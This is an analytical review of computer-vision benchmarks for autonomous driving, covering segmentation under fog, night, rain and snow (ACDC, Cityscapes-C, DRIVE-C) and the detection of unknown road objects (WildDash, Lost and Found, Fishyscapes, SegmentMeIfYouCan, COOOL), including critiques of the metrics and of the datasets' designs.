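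RefineNet recognised people less well in fog than at night. Its IoU for "person" was 27.4% in fog, 40.8% at night, 44.1% in snow and 44.2% in rain. DeepLabv3+, trained on labelled images of each condition, also did worse on people in fog (53.5%) than at night (67.4%). Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that distant people already look small and that fog removes their contrast. The choice of places could also play a part. ACDC pairs each foggy image with a clear image of the same street, not a night image, so the foggy streets may have had fewer people close to the camera.

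It is unclear how much of the fall from 65.1 to 38.0 the weather caused. ACDC was recorded with a GoPro action camera instead of the Cityscapes cameras, and on highways and country roads as well as in cities. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that ACDC allows them to study visual conditions in isolation because Cityscapes also comes from central Europe. Scoring the same network on the clear partner images would be a useful check, but the 2021 edition of ACDC has labels only for the adverse ones. The pairs helped the annotators and can help training methods that use unlabelled images, but the comparison is still between adverse conditions in Switzerland and clear weather elsewhere.

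### What labelled adverse images add

Training on ACDC's 1,600 labelled training images raised the test scores enormously:

| Network | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on ACDC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | 43.7 | 65.3 | 21.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 38.0 | 55.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 41.6 | 70.0 | 28.4 |
| HRNet | 35.3 | 75.0 | 39.7 |

HRNet went from last place to first. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it has enough capacity to fit Cityscapes too closely. When they trained it on both datasets together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, compared with 80.4% and 75.0% after training on only one dataset. This suggests that training for snow need not make a network worse in sunshine. It is weaker evidence that HRNet had overfitted to Cityscapes, since a network that had never trained on dark streets would also benefit from joint training.

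The first labeled images improve the score most. DeepLabv2 reached 47.1% with 100 labeled ACDC images, 49.3% with 200 and 55.3% with all 1,600. At 3.3 hours per image, the first 100 took about 330 hours to label and raised the score 9.1 points above that of the version trained on Cityscapes, while the other 1,500 took almost 5,000 hours and added 8.2 points.

These gains don't all come from learning about the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ network on each condition and tested it on all four:

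| Tested in | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on fog | Trained on night | Trained on rain | Trained on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 45.7 | 68.7 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 59.2 |
| Night | 25.0 | 40.7 | 59.2 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 63.5 | 55.6 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 63.5 | 70.5 |

The network trained on night images scored 12.8 points more in fog than the Cityscapes network, even though its training images contain no fog. This is more than half of the 23.0 points gained by training on fog itself. Night and fog both lower contrast, which may explain some of the improvement. Familiarity with the camera, Swiss streets or the habits of ACDC's annotators may explain the rest. In rain and snow, the night-trained network achieved only about a quarter of the gain, so a network seems to learn most of what it needs for a snowy road from snow, or at least from other daytime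 weather.

Sakaridis and colleagues also conclude that what a network learns at night carries over to other conditions better than the reverse. The night network averages 54.6 on the other three conditions, while the other networks average 41.6 at night. But night is harder for all the networks, which exaggerates the difference. Dividing each score by that of the specialist for the same condition gives averages of 77% and 70%, a much smaller advantage for the night network.

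### Newer networks

Labels are expensive, so many researchers try to adapt a network trained on Cityscapes using unlabeled images of adverse conditions. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods on DeepLabv2. Only two beat the unadapted network, and the better one scored 45.7%, less than the same network trained with 100 labels.

That result is out of date. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9% on the ACDC test set after adaptation without ACDC labels, and *Ultra* (2026) reports 73.0%. Both are within about two points of HRNet's 2021 score with all the labels. Both also start from HRDA, which is much stronger than DeepLabv2, so better adaptation accounts for only part of the improvement. Both papers claim the state of the art for this task, but the community leaderboard *Domain Adaptation on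 Cityscapes to ACDC* lists 77.6% for Rein (2023) and 78.8% for SoRA (2024). The leaderboard depends on what people submit, so there may be higher scores it doesn't list.

Networks have also become more robust without any adaptation. *FRIEREN* (2025) starts from a network that scores 81.9% on Cityscapes and 61.9% on ACDC, a loss of 20 points. HRNet had nearly the same score on Cityscapes but lost 45 points. The 2021 scores are therefore not good evidence of how current networks perform in fog or snow.

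Night remains the hardest condition. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that SegFormer-B5, again trained only on Cityscapes, scores 69.2% on ACDC in fog, 59.8% in rain, 57.5% in snow and 40.3% at night. Its score is 36 points higher than DeepLabv2's in 2021 in fog, but only 10 points higher at night. The two studies may have used different parts of ACDC, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact differences.

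The same survey covers methods that let a network keep adjusting itself to unlabelled images while in use. The best one in its table raised SegFormer's average from 56.7% to 60.9% and its night score to 44.2%. Two early methods, which adjust a component called batch normalisation, made SegFormer worse. SegFormer uses a different kind of normalisation. *LiDSeg* (2026) presents networks designed for efficiency and trained on labelled images from all four ACDC conditions, including night, but night is still their weakest condition, at 54.9% to 56.0%.

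### What re-recording leaves uncontrolled

Driving the same route twice keeps the buildings, the road layout and roughly the viewpoint, but the traffic, parked cars, leaves and roadworks change between drives. A junction may have ten pedestrians in the clear image and none in the rain. This hardly matters for a class like "road", but a score for people will partly reflect who happened to be there.

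The camera's position also changed with the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues mounted it outside, in front of the windscreen, for clear and night drives, and behind the windscreen for fog, rain and snow. Mounting it inside probably protected the camera, but it means that a rainy image was taken through glass and its clear partner was not. Drops and reflections on the windscreen, which WildDash treats as a separate hazard, therefore count as effects of rain. The night images lack the streaks that oncoming headlights make on a dirty windscreen, so they may be easier than images from a camera inside a car.

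All the images come from one model of camera in one country. A small action camera produces more noise in the dark than a larger sensor would, so the night scores partly reflect the camera. Images of Swiss towns also can't test how a network would cope with rain on an unpaved road. IDD-AW, a dataset from the Indian research institute IIIT, fills some of this gap with 5,000 labelled images of unstructured roads in rain, fog, low light and snow. Each is paired with a near-infrared image instead of a clear-weather one. If both images show the same moment, the traffic matches exactly, but any fog is also in both, so the pair has no clear view to compare against.

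### Degrading images by computer

Adding the hazard by computer avoids all these differences. The traffic, camera and viewpoint stay the same, and the original labels still fit because the objects stay where they were. Cityscapes-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to Cityscapes images, including noise, blur, fog, snow and compression, each at five strengths. Every image therefore has 75 degraded versions. The usual summary is a relative score, the average over all of them divided by the score on clear images:

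$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\frac{1}{15 \times 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_{c,k}}{s_{\text{clear}}}$$

Here $s_{c,k}$ is the score under corruption $c$ at strength $k$. Like WildDash's impact, this is a ratio, so it can make a detector look less robust than one that does worse on both clear and degraded images.

The average can also hide a complete failure. If a detector keeps 70% of its score under 14 corruptions and none in fog, its relative score is still 65%.

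*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies the same idea to video. It uses ten clips of about four seconds each, from drives in Michigan on two days in April 2026, and applies each of 12 corruptions to every clip at five strengths, which gives 600 degraded clips. The corruptions include glare, lens occlusion, and over- and underexposure, so they are closer to WildDash's list of hazards than ACDC's four conditions are.

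DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes or pixel labels. A researcher can run a detector on a clear clip and its foggy version and count how many detections disappear, but can't tell whether the detections in the clear clip were correct. This comparison measures consistency, which even a detector that never finds anything would have.

Aher tested a network that rates the state of the camera image on a "sensor health" scale from 0 to 1, rather than testing detectors. A formula computes the correct rating from the type and strength of the corruption. Aher reports that this rating falls steadily with strength for all 12 corruptions and takes this as confirmation that the scale works, but the result is almost guaranteed because the formula uses strength. Nobody has shown in this dataset that a clip with a health of 0.4 causes more detection errors than one with 0.6.

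The network's ratings correlated at only 0.34 with the correct ones. They tracked underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73) well, but sensor noise (−0.16) and compression (0.09) not at all. These figures rest on few scenes, because the 50 clips for each corruption show the same ten streets. The development and test halves also each cover all the scenes, so a network tuned on one half is tested on the same streets in the other. Sakaridis and colleagues avoided this overlap by splitting their data geographically.

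### Stop signs in a simulator

A simulator gives even more control, because it can change the weather, the sun and the distance to an object separately. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the American standards institute NIST used the CARLA simulator to study how well five object detectors recognise a stop sign as a car approaches it.

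They judge the detectors by whether the car could still stop. At a speed of $s$ km/h, with a reaction time of $r$ seconds and a friction coefficient $f$ between tyres and road, the stopping distance in metres is

$$\frac{s \times r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 \times f}$$

At 48 km/h (30 mph) and with a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt ($f$ = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f$ = 0.25). If the detectors recognise the sign only from 40 metres, that is early enough on a dry road but too late on a wet one. Rain can make the sign harder to recognise, and it also doubles the distance from which the car needs to recognise it. mIoU and detection scores don't measure this second effect.

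Vassilev and colleagues decide whether the sign counts as recognised by setting any detector confidence below 0.20 to zero and then averaging the five values. If the detectors report 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.15, the average is 0.6. The standard deviation, here 0.32, measures how much the detectors disagree. The average has to exceed a chosen threshold while the car is still farther from the sign than its stopping distance.

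Fog and low sun harmed recognition the most, and the harm grew with distance. The detectors were also less reliable when signs were partly hidden, and adding bad weather lowered performance. Both measures are useful because disagreement alone can mislead. If all five detectors miss the sign in thick fog, the standard deviation is zero, just as it would be if they had all recognised it with equal confidence.

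The detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and not on CARLA's computer graphics, so some of their uncertainty may come from the way the simulator draws a stop sign. Comparing clear and foggy scenes within the simulator largely cancels this out, unless simulated fog looks even less natural than simulated clear weather. Vassilev and colleagues checked their findings against recordings from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively, so the size of each effect is known only for CARLA.

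### How closely artificial weather resembles the real thing

Fog is a good example of what can go wrong, because its effect depends on distance. In the usual model, the brightness of a pixel is

$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the brightness without fog, $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself, $d$ is the distance to the object and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per metre, 74% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from a car 100 metres away. To add such fog to a photograph, a program needs the distance of every pixel. DRIVE-C comes from a single camera without a laser scanner, so its fog has to rely on estimated distances or ignore them.

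Darkness is harder to imitate. DRIVE-C's low-light corruption lowers a clip's brightness and amplifies its noise. If the clip was filmed at noon, the result still has the sun's shadows and lacks headlights, street lamps and lit windows, so it is a fair imitation of footage from a camera with a faulty exposure setting but not of a street at night.

ACDC's results include a rough test of artificial fog. Among the networks that Sakaridis and colleagues ran on their real foggy images were several versions of RefineNet with different training:

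| Training | Score in real fog |
|---|---|
| Clear Cityscapes images | 46.4 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 45.6 |
| Cityscapes with improved artificial fog, plus real fog without labels | 51.2 |
| Adaptation to night images | 50.7 |

Training on artificial fog alone did not improve the average. It raised the IoU for road from 64.4% to 72.3% but lowered the IoU for sky from 93.9% to 77.9%. Training on night images, which contain no fog, helped more. These results are only limited evidence against artificial fog, because they concern one method from before 2021 and the networks differ in more than their training images.

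Musat (2021) had more success in *Multi Weather City Adverse Weather Stacking for Autonomous Driving*, using neural networks to redraw clear-weather photographs in other weather. Training on the redrawn images improved object detection and instance segmentation in every real adverse condition tested, in many cases by more than 10 percentage points. The quality of the imitation therefore matters, and a single failure doesn't justify dismissing artificial weather.

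Both results are about training, so they don't show whether artificial fog makes a good test. An artificial test set could be useful if it ranked networks in the same order as real fog does, even if training on it helped little. Good training results also wouldn't rule out a misleading test, because a network may learn to handle the artificial fog in particular.

For now, the two kinds of test suit different questions. An artificial test can measure how much blur a detector tolerates by raising the blur step by step while everything else stays the same, which is impossible in real driving. But a real snowy road is much better evidence of whether a network can find the edge of a snow-covered road, even with different traffic and a windscreen in the way.

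ACDC's pairs would allow a direct check of artificial fog. A researcher could add fog to the clear image of a street, then test several networks on both that image and the real foggy one. Roads and buildings are in nearly the same place in both, so their labels could be used for both after a small correction for the viewpoint. If the networks ranked in the same order and lost about as many points, engineers could trust the artificial version for fog of that density. The real foggy images were taken through a windscreen, unlike the clear ones, so the researcher would first have to record some new clear images through glass.

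## Tests with images and objects the system was never meant to label

A car's camera can produce an image with no street in it, for instance when its cable fails, and an ordinary street can contain something that isn't on any label list, such as a mattress that has fallen off a van. These cases differ from fog and darkness, which make a street harder to recognise but leave every part of it with a correct label. A network with 19 classes will assign one of the 19 to the mattress unless it can mark content as unknown.

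WildDash covers the first problem with negative test cases, images outside the system's task. The first edition has 15 of them, in three groups of five:

- altered street scenes: one with red and blue swapped, one in black and white, one upside down, one with inverted colours, and one cut up and rearranged
- images without a scene: a close-up of a white wall, sensor noise, two kinds of reception noise, and a black picture with an error message
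- real scenes that have nothing to do with driving: clouds, an anthill, an indoor group photo, an aquarium, and a road scene made of toys.

The 144 negative test cases in WildDash 2 include drone footage, abstract paintings of traffic, a blank frame and an indoor volleyball match.

### How WildDash scores these images

An upside-down street is outside the task, but people can still recognise the road in it. Zendel and colleagues therefore accept either the void label or the class a person would recognise for each pixel in such an image. A pixel on a face in a group photo may be labelled "person" or void, but only void is correct for pure noise. For panoptic output, the WildDash 2 benchmark keeps a predicted object if it matches a labelled one of the same class, and replaces pixels the network marked as invalid with the best available labels, so they count as correct.

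Ordinary scores give no credit for a void output. As Zendel and colleagues put it in the WildDash 2 paper, admitting defeat always lowers the score, so a network that labels everything normally has an advantage over a more cautious one. This is slightly too strong, because a wrong label also costs something. If a network labels an unclear pixel as "car" and is right, the class gains a true positive. If it is wrong, the class gains a false positive, which lowers its IoU by less. For a single pixel in a large image, labelling it as "car" raises the expected score whenever

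$$p > \frac{IoU}{1 + IoU}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the pixel shows a car and $IoU$ is the network's current score for that class. With an IoU of 50%, the limit is one third. A developer who wants the best mIoU should thus have the network output "car" even where it is wrong three times out of five.

A program that marked every pixel of every image as void would get full marks on the negative test cases and nothing on the rest. WildDash weights the two results by number of frames, with negative test cases counting for 18.6%, so this program would score 18.6 out of 100. The rules forbid treating negative frames differently by hand, but they allow a program to detect such frames from their content. For networks without a void class, WildDash suggests a "quick /dirty hack" that outputs void wherever the highest class probability is below a threshold.

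The three baseline networks of 2018, which differed mainly in their training images, scored poorly:

| Training images | mIoU on ordinary WildDash test images | mIoU on negative test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15.4 | 7.2 |
| Part of Mapillary | 27.4 | 12.9 |
| All public Mapillary images | 29.8 | 27.4 |

Training on all of Mapillary instead of part of it added 14.5 points on the negative test cases, but only 2.4 on ordinary images. With 15 images and one training run per network, a few images could account for the difference.

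Zendel and colleagues trained these networks only on the evaluated classes, so the networks presumably had no void output and scored by labelling recognisable content such as the black-and-white street. If so, the scores measure how well each network copes with strange colours and viewpoints, and give little indication of whether a system can detect that an image is unusable. The network trained on all of Mapillary showed some sign of this ability. Its confidence was much lower on altered and out-of-scope images, so a confidence threshold would have turned some of its errors into void labels. On upside-down images, its labels depended partly on position, and road and sky were competing labels for the top of the picture.

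In WildDash 2, the network trained on Mapillary had a PQ of 17.1% on negative test cases, and further training on a mix of WildDash 2 and Mapillary images raised this to 21.1%. Each network's PQ was about twice as high on ordinary frames. Both negative-case scores are very low for a test that a network could get entirely right by labelling every pixel void. Under WildDash's weighting, the further-trained network has a combined score of 38.3. Adding a detector that labelled the negative frames entirely void and left the others unchanged would raise that score to about 53.

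### Two scores for finding outliers

A detector of unknown content, or *outlier detector*, gives each pixel a score, and a higher score means the pixel is more likely to be unknown. Somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system reacts. Researchers usually compare detectors with two measures that don't depend on one particular threshold.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, three of which show an unknown object. Sorted from the highest score to the lowest, they are

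**unknown**, ordinary, **unknown**, ordinary, ordinary, **unknown**, ordinary, ordinary, ordinary, ordinary.

*Average precision* (AP), which KITTI uses for boxes, is calculated here over pixels. At each unknown pixel in the list, one calculates the share of pixels up to and including that one that are unknown. The shares here are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and their average is 0.72, or 72%. A perfect detector would put all three unknown pixels first and score 100%. A detector with random scores gets an AP roughly equal to the share of unknown pixels in the data, so an AP that is excellent on one dataset may be no better than random on another.

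The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* (FPR95) is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones. A lower rate is better. With only three unknown pixels, the detector has to catch all three, which means flagging the first six pixels. Three of those six are ordinary, out of seven ordinary pixels overall, so the FPR95 is 3/7, or 43%.

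A detector with a low FPR95 can still produce mostly false alarms. If an object covers 1,000 pixels of a one-megapixel image, a detector with an FPR95 of 2% flags 950 pixels of the object and about 20,000 pixels of ordinary street.

### Outlier detectors on WildDash

The simplest outlier detector needs no extra training. A segmentation network already calculates a probability for each class at each pixel, and if even the highest one is low, the pixel may show something outside the known classes. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this on WildDash and found that it hardly worked. The low probabilities appeared mostly along the borders between objects, on small objects and in the distance, all of which occur in ordinary street scenes.

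A network's highest class probability can be low for two reasons. At the edge of a car, the network may give 50% to "car" and 49% to "road", since the pixel could belong to either. On a mattress, it may give 50% to "wall" and spread the rest over several classes, because none of them fits. The highest probability is the same in both cases. Borders also cover many pixels. If they cover 40,000 pixels of an image, the mattress covers 2,000, and a threshold flags both, about 95% of the flagged pixels will be false alarms.

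Bevandić and colleagues instead trained a separate network to tell street images from those in ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They labelled every ImageNet pixel as an outlier and every pixel of the driving datasets as ordinary. Some of the outlier labels are wrong, since ImageNet also contains cars. But cars appear in only about one in 100 ImageNet images and in almost every street image, so when the network trains on both kinds equally often, correctly labelled cars greatly outnumber mislabelled ones.

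To calculate the AP on the WildDash test set, they counted all pixels of the 15 negative test cases as outliers and all other pixels as ordinary. They repeated the calculation without the five altered street scenes, which they considered too similar to ordinary ones.

| Detector | Training images | AP, all negative test cases | AP, without altered streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Cityscapes | 11.9 | 10.1 |
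| Highest class probability | Cityscapes, WildDash validation set | 19.3 | 17.6 |
| Separate network | Cityscapes, ImageNet | 24.8 | 32.1 |
| Separate network | Mapillary, ImageNet | 67.4 | 89.2 |
| Separate network | Cityscapes, WildDash validation set, ImageNet | 71.4 | 96.2 |

Since 15 of the 156 test images are negative, random scores would give an AP of about 10%. Using the Cityscapes network's highest class probability as the score gives an AP barely above that.

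The separate network trained on Cityscapes and ImageNet also failed, because it classified all WildDash test images as outliers, including the ordinary ones, along with 94% of the pixels in Mapillary's validation images. The Cityscapes images all come from the same camera setup, so the network could learn to recognise the camera instead of the street. The version trained on Mapillary wrongly flagged only 0.01% of the pixels in the Cityscapes test images. An outlier detector therefore needs varied ordinary examples as much as it needs examples of outliers.

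A year later, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2019) combined the two tasks in one network in a follow-up paper, *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift*. They gave a segmentation network a second output for the probability that a pixel is an outlier, and the final label is void where this probability exceeds a threshold. They also submitted a variant with a single output, trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes on outliers. The two networks scored 54.3% and 52.8% mIoU on WildDash's negative test cases, against 15.7% to 43.6% for the six earlier submissions they were compared with. They also had the highest mIoU on ordinary images, 43.8% and 43.3%, so labelling outliers as void need not reduce accuracy on those images.

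Both networks detected all ten images that showed noise, blank surfaces or scenes unrelated to driving. These included digital noise and toy bricks, which have no category in ImageNet. In one failure case, both networks confused road and sky because of where each normally appears in an image.

The network with two outputs was particularly weak on visual hazards. Its impact for overexposure was −35%, compared with −24% for the single-output variant, and for lens distortion it was −22% compared with −7%. According to Bevandić and colleagues, the network tended to mark pixels in such images as outliers. WildDash counts this as an error if the pixel has a label, since a person could recognise the content. But for a car driving into low sun, a void label may be safer than a wrong "road". The benchmark rewards caution on negative test cases and penalises it on ordinary images, although no natural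 boundary separates a very overexposed street from an unusable image.

Bevandić and colleagues concluded that detecting entire outlier images is easy, and suggested using it to check for a covered, dirty or faulty camera. Finding an unknown object within a normal street scene was harder. Average precision was 47% for animals pasted into WildDash images, compared with over 99% for whole images of other scenes. For the animals, it dropped to 3% when the network had not trained on pasted objects.

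### Objects on a real road

In practice, an unknown object on the road is a more pressing problem than an upside-down camera. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) cites figures of 25,000 crashes a year caused by road debris in the United States and about 150 deaths from lost cargo in 2011. The team, at the carmaker Daimler, created the first public dataset devoted to this problem. It shows 37 types of object, including a pallet and a football, on the road in 13 street settings. Nine of the types appear only in the test set. The 112 sequences come from a pair of side-by-side cameras, and every tenth frame, 2,104 in total, has labels for the obstacles and the free road.

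Pinggera and colleagues scored detectors by pixel and by object. Their own detector didn't use object classes. For each small patch of the image, it checked whether a flat surface like a road or an upright one agreed better with the two camera views. It found objects as little as 5 cm high from 20 metres away with few false alarms. By the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, 20 metres is enough to stop from about 40 km/h on dry asphalt, or from 28 km/h on wet asphalt.

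The great advantage of a detector based on shape is that it can find kinds of objects that no one has ever labelled. But it needs two cameras and enough visible texture, and it cannot find an unknown object that lies flat. Pinggera and colleagues excluded very flat objects from the evaluation because they considered them harmless.

Later researchers who wanted to use the dataset for single-image networks found problems with its labels. The dataset labels children and bicycles as road hazards, which makes sense for driving but not for a test of unknown objects, because Cityscapes has labels for both. The original labels also cover only the objects and the road, so researchers can't use them to check whether a detector wrongly flags a building.

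### Objects pasted into photographs

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) corrected both problems. They labelled the background and removed the sequences with children and bicycles, which left 100 public and 275 hidden images. They also made two larger test sets by pasting objects into Cityscapes images. Fishyscapes Static has 1,000 hidden images with cats, sofas, boats and other objects from PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. For Fishyscapes Web, a program searches the internet for new objects every three months. Participants submit their software instead of its results, so the organisers can test a detector on objects chosen after it was written.

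The first results, all for versions of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+, include these:

| Detector | AP, Lost & Found | FPR95, Lost & Found | AP, Static | AP, Web March 2019 | AP, Web June 2019 | mIoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 80.3 |
| Highest class probability | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 80.3 |
| Extra class for void pixels | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
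| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Embedding density | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 80.3 |

The extra class was trained on Cityscapes pixels labelled void. Dirichlet DeepLab also trained on void pixels, and learned to spread probability evenly across the classes for them. Embedding density measures how unusual the network's internal description of an image patch is compared with those of the training images.

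None of these detectors was good enough for a car. Dirichlet DeepLab had by far the best AP on the real objects of Lost & Found, but to catch 95% of their pixels it would also have flagged almost half of all ordinary pixels. The extra void class had a much lower AP but would have flagged half as many ordinary pixels. Both methods reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary streets by about ten points. Embedding density left that accuracy unchanged because it works with an already trained network.

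The embedding-density results also illustrate the main objection to pasted objects. A pasted dog has slightly wrong edges, lighting and noise, so a detector may find it because of these artefacts and miss a real dog. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the pasting by adding motion blur, depth blur and glow effects and changing the colour adjustment. The embedding-density detector's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the AP of the detector based on the highest class probability did not change. The objects were also new, but harder objects should have lowered the other detectors' scores too, and several of those scores rose.

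The same detector had the highest AP on the pasted objects in Static but only 4.3% on the real objects in Lost & Found, far behind Dirichlet DeepLab's 34.3%. Pasting artefacts are one possible reason, but the real objects are also much smaller, and Lost & Found shows housing areas, industrial areas and car parks that look different from most of Cityscapes.

Researchers can test whether a detector reacts to pasting artefacts by pasting in familiar objects. In 2018, Bevandić and colleagues built a control set of 288 Cityscapes images, each with an object pasted in from another Cityscapes image. If a detector flags a pasted car as unknown, it is reacting to the pasting, since the car itself is familiar.

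### Objects in a simulator

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues avoided pasting in *A Benchmark for Anomaly Segmentation* (2019) by placing three-dimensional models of objects in the CARLA driving simulator. The simulator draws the object together with the street, so light and perspective match. Their dataset, StreetHazards, has 1,500 test images with 250 different objects, far more than in Lost and Found. The networks train on three simulated towns and the test images come from two others, so the background is new too.

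Using the highest class probability gave an FPR95 of 33.7% and an AP of 6.6%. The AUROC was 87.7%, meaning that an unknown pixel had a higher outlier score than an ordinary one in 87.7% of random pairs. The detector was still nearly useless for finding objects, because ordinary pixels are so much more numerous. As on WildDash, many false alarms were along the edges of objects. Smoothing the probabilities across neighbouring pixels lowered the FPR95 to 29.9% but did not improve the AP.

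A detector trained on simulated streets may not work on real ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues also built BDD-Anomaly from real photographs in BDD100K. They treated motorcycles and trains as the unknown objects and removed all images containing either from the training set. The unknown objects are therefore real and were not pasted in, but there are only two types. Results were similar to those on StreetHazards. A "background" class does not necessarily capture unknown objects. On these photographs, a network trained with one gave unknown pixels a lower background probability than ordinary pixels in more than two thirds of pairs.

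### SegmentMeIfYouCan

By 2021, researchers could test on real images with few kinds of object or artificial images with many. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two test sets with hidden labels to provide more variety in real images.

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 photographs from the web, each of a different scene. They show 26 types of unknown object, meaning objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as animals and unusual vehicles. These can appear anywhere in the image. The 327 images in RoadObstacle21 show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland. The detector has to find everything that stands on the road, and only the road area counts towards the score. This avoids arguments about whether a rickshaw is an unknown object or an odd kind of car, since a driver must not hit it either way.

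Average precision (AP) should be interpreted separately for the two sets because unknown objects cover 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.12% in RoadObstacle21. With void pixels excluded, random scores would give an AP of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

Pixel scores favour large objects here too, so Chan and colleagues also score each connected region. They adjusted the IoU because a detector may merge two nearby boxes into one predicted region. In their illustration, ordinary IoU gives such a region 0.50, although it covers both objects, while the adjusted version gives 0.99. A car has to avoid both boxes anyway, so it matters little whether the detector counts them as one obstacle or two.

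These test sets provide little evidence about how systems handle unknown objects under visual hazards. Chan and colleagues list snow and night among the conditions in RoadObstacle21, although *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, describes the images as taken in clear weather by day. Chan and colleagues left 85 additional images of night scenes and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, out of their experiments because these images differ too much from the others. None of the main scores covers a dark object on an unlit road in the rain, which is among the most dangerous things a car can encounter.

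### Recent scores and the meaning of "unknown"

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AP of 69.5% on the public Lost & Found images of Fishyscapes, compared with 46.0% for Mask2Anomaly, the method it builds on. Its FPR95 on the public Static images is 2.3%, and its AP on RoadAnomaly21 is 6.4 points higher than Mask2Anomaly's. The best AP on Lost & Found in 2019 was 34.3%, but that was on the hidden images, and part of the gain since then may come from tuning to the public ones.

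Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on both Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. Like the 2026 method above, it combines images with language, using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web.

Such a model has very probably trained on pictures of cows, sofas and kangaroos. If it flags a cow on the road, this shows that it can tell a cow from the Cityscapes classes, which is useful, but not that it would flag something it had never encountered. The photographs in RoadAnomaly21 also come from the web, so a model may have trained on some of them even though the labels are hidden.

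The problem is older than CLIP. Bevandić and colleagues started all their 2018 networks from versions pretrained on ImageNet, which has many categories of animals, and Hendrycks and colleagues did the same with their segmentation networks. "Unknown" in these tests has always meant absent from the list of labels, and Chan and colleagues define it that way. Blum and colleagues had the stricter aim of measuring whether a detector can tell ordinary streets from anything else, and warned that a detector trained on known outliers may only have learned to tell streets from those outliers. They tried to prevent this by adding new objects every quarter, but a new photograph of a sofa is not much of a test of unfamiliar objects for a model trained on millions of sofas.

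The looser meaning may be enough for a carmaker, since the web has many pictures of most things that fall off lorries. However, a high score is then evidence about rare but familiar things. The nine new objects in Lost and Found or the 31 in RoadObstacle21 can't show how a system would react to something that is also missing from the web.

### Unlabelled hazards in video

*COOOL* (2024), short for "Challenge Of Out-Of-Label", uses video because a photograph shows that an object is on the road but not whether the car needs to react to it. A plastic bag blowing across the road needs no reaction, but a wild boar at the roadside may run out a second later. The benchmark consists of 200 dashcam clips with hazards that driving datasets normally have no label for, such as kangaroos, boars, plastic bags and smoke, alongside ordinary cars and pedestrians. University and high-school students, supervised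 by researchers, marked the objects in every frame and tagged how the car moved and what its driver decided.

COOOL is for testing only, so participants must use systems trained on other data. In the accompanying competition, they must pick out the hazard among all the objects in view. According to *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), an entry that relied on pretrained models, they must also describe the hazard in words. A detector that outputs only "unknown" would fail the description task. Pretraining on web data is a legitimate advantage on COOOL, since a system can name a kangaroo only if it has already learned the word.

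The tags for the driver's behaviour add information that the image benchmarks lack. If the driver braked, the object probably mattered. The absence of a reaction is weaker evidence that the object didn't matter, because the driver may have failed to notice it. COOOL's successor, *2COOOL* (2025), was a workshop on out-of-label hazards at the computer-vision conference ICCV. It describes COOOL as one of the first datasets dedicated to novelty in driving.

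COOOL has 200 clips, so the results for any one type of hazard must be based on a handful of cases. It is also mainly about driving hazards. A kangaroo in bright sunshine, for example, is easy to see but hard to identify and predict.

### What a false alarm can cost

All these tests reward finding the object, but a car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause an accident if the vehicle behind it is too close. Neither AP nor FPR95 can be used to calculate how often this would happen, because both count pixels regardless of location. They don't distinguish 1,000 harmless wrong pixels scattered along the edges of buildings from 1,000 in one patch in the middle of the lane, which may look like a box.

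A detector's rate of false alarms has to be extremely low because it processes so many frames. Pinggera and colleagues' method processes up to 20 frames a second. At that speed, a false obstacle in one frame out of 100,000 would mean a false alarm about every 83 minutes of driving. A car can wait until several frames show the obstacle before it brakes, which removes random errors. Waiting helps less with a patch of tar or a shadow, which looks the same in every frame, and it uses up some of the distance needed to stop.

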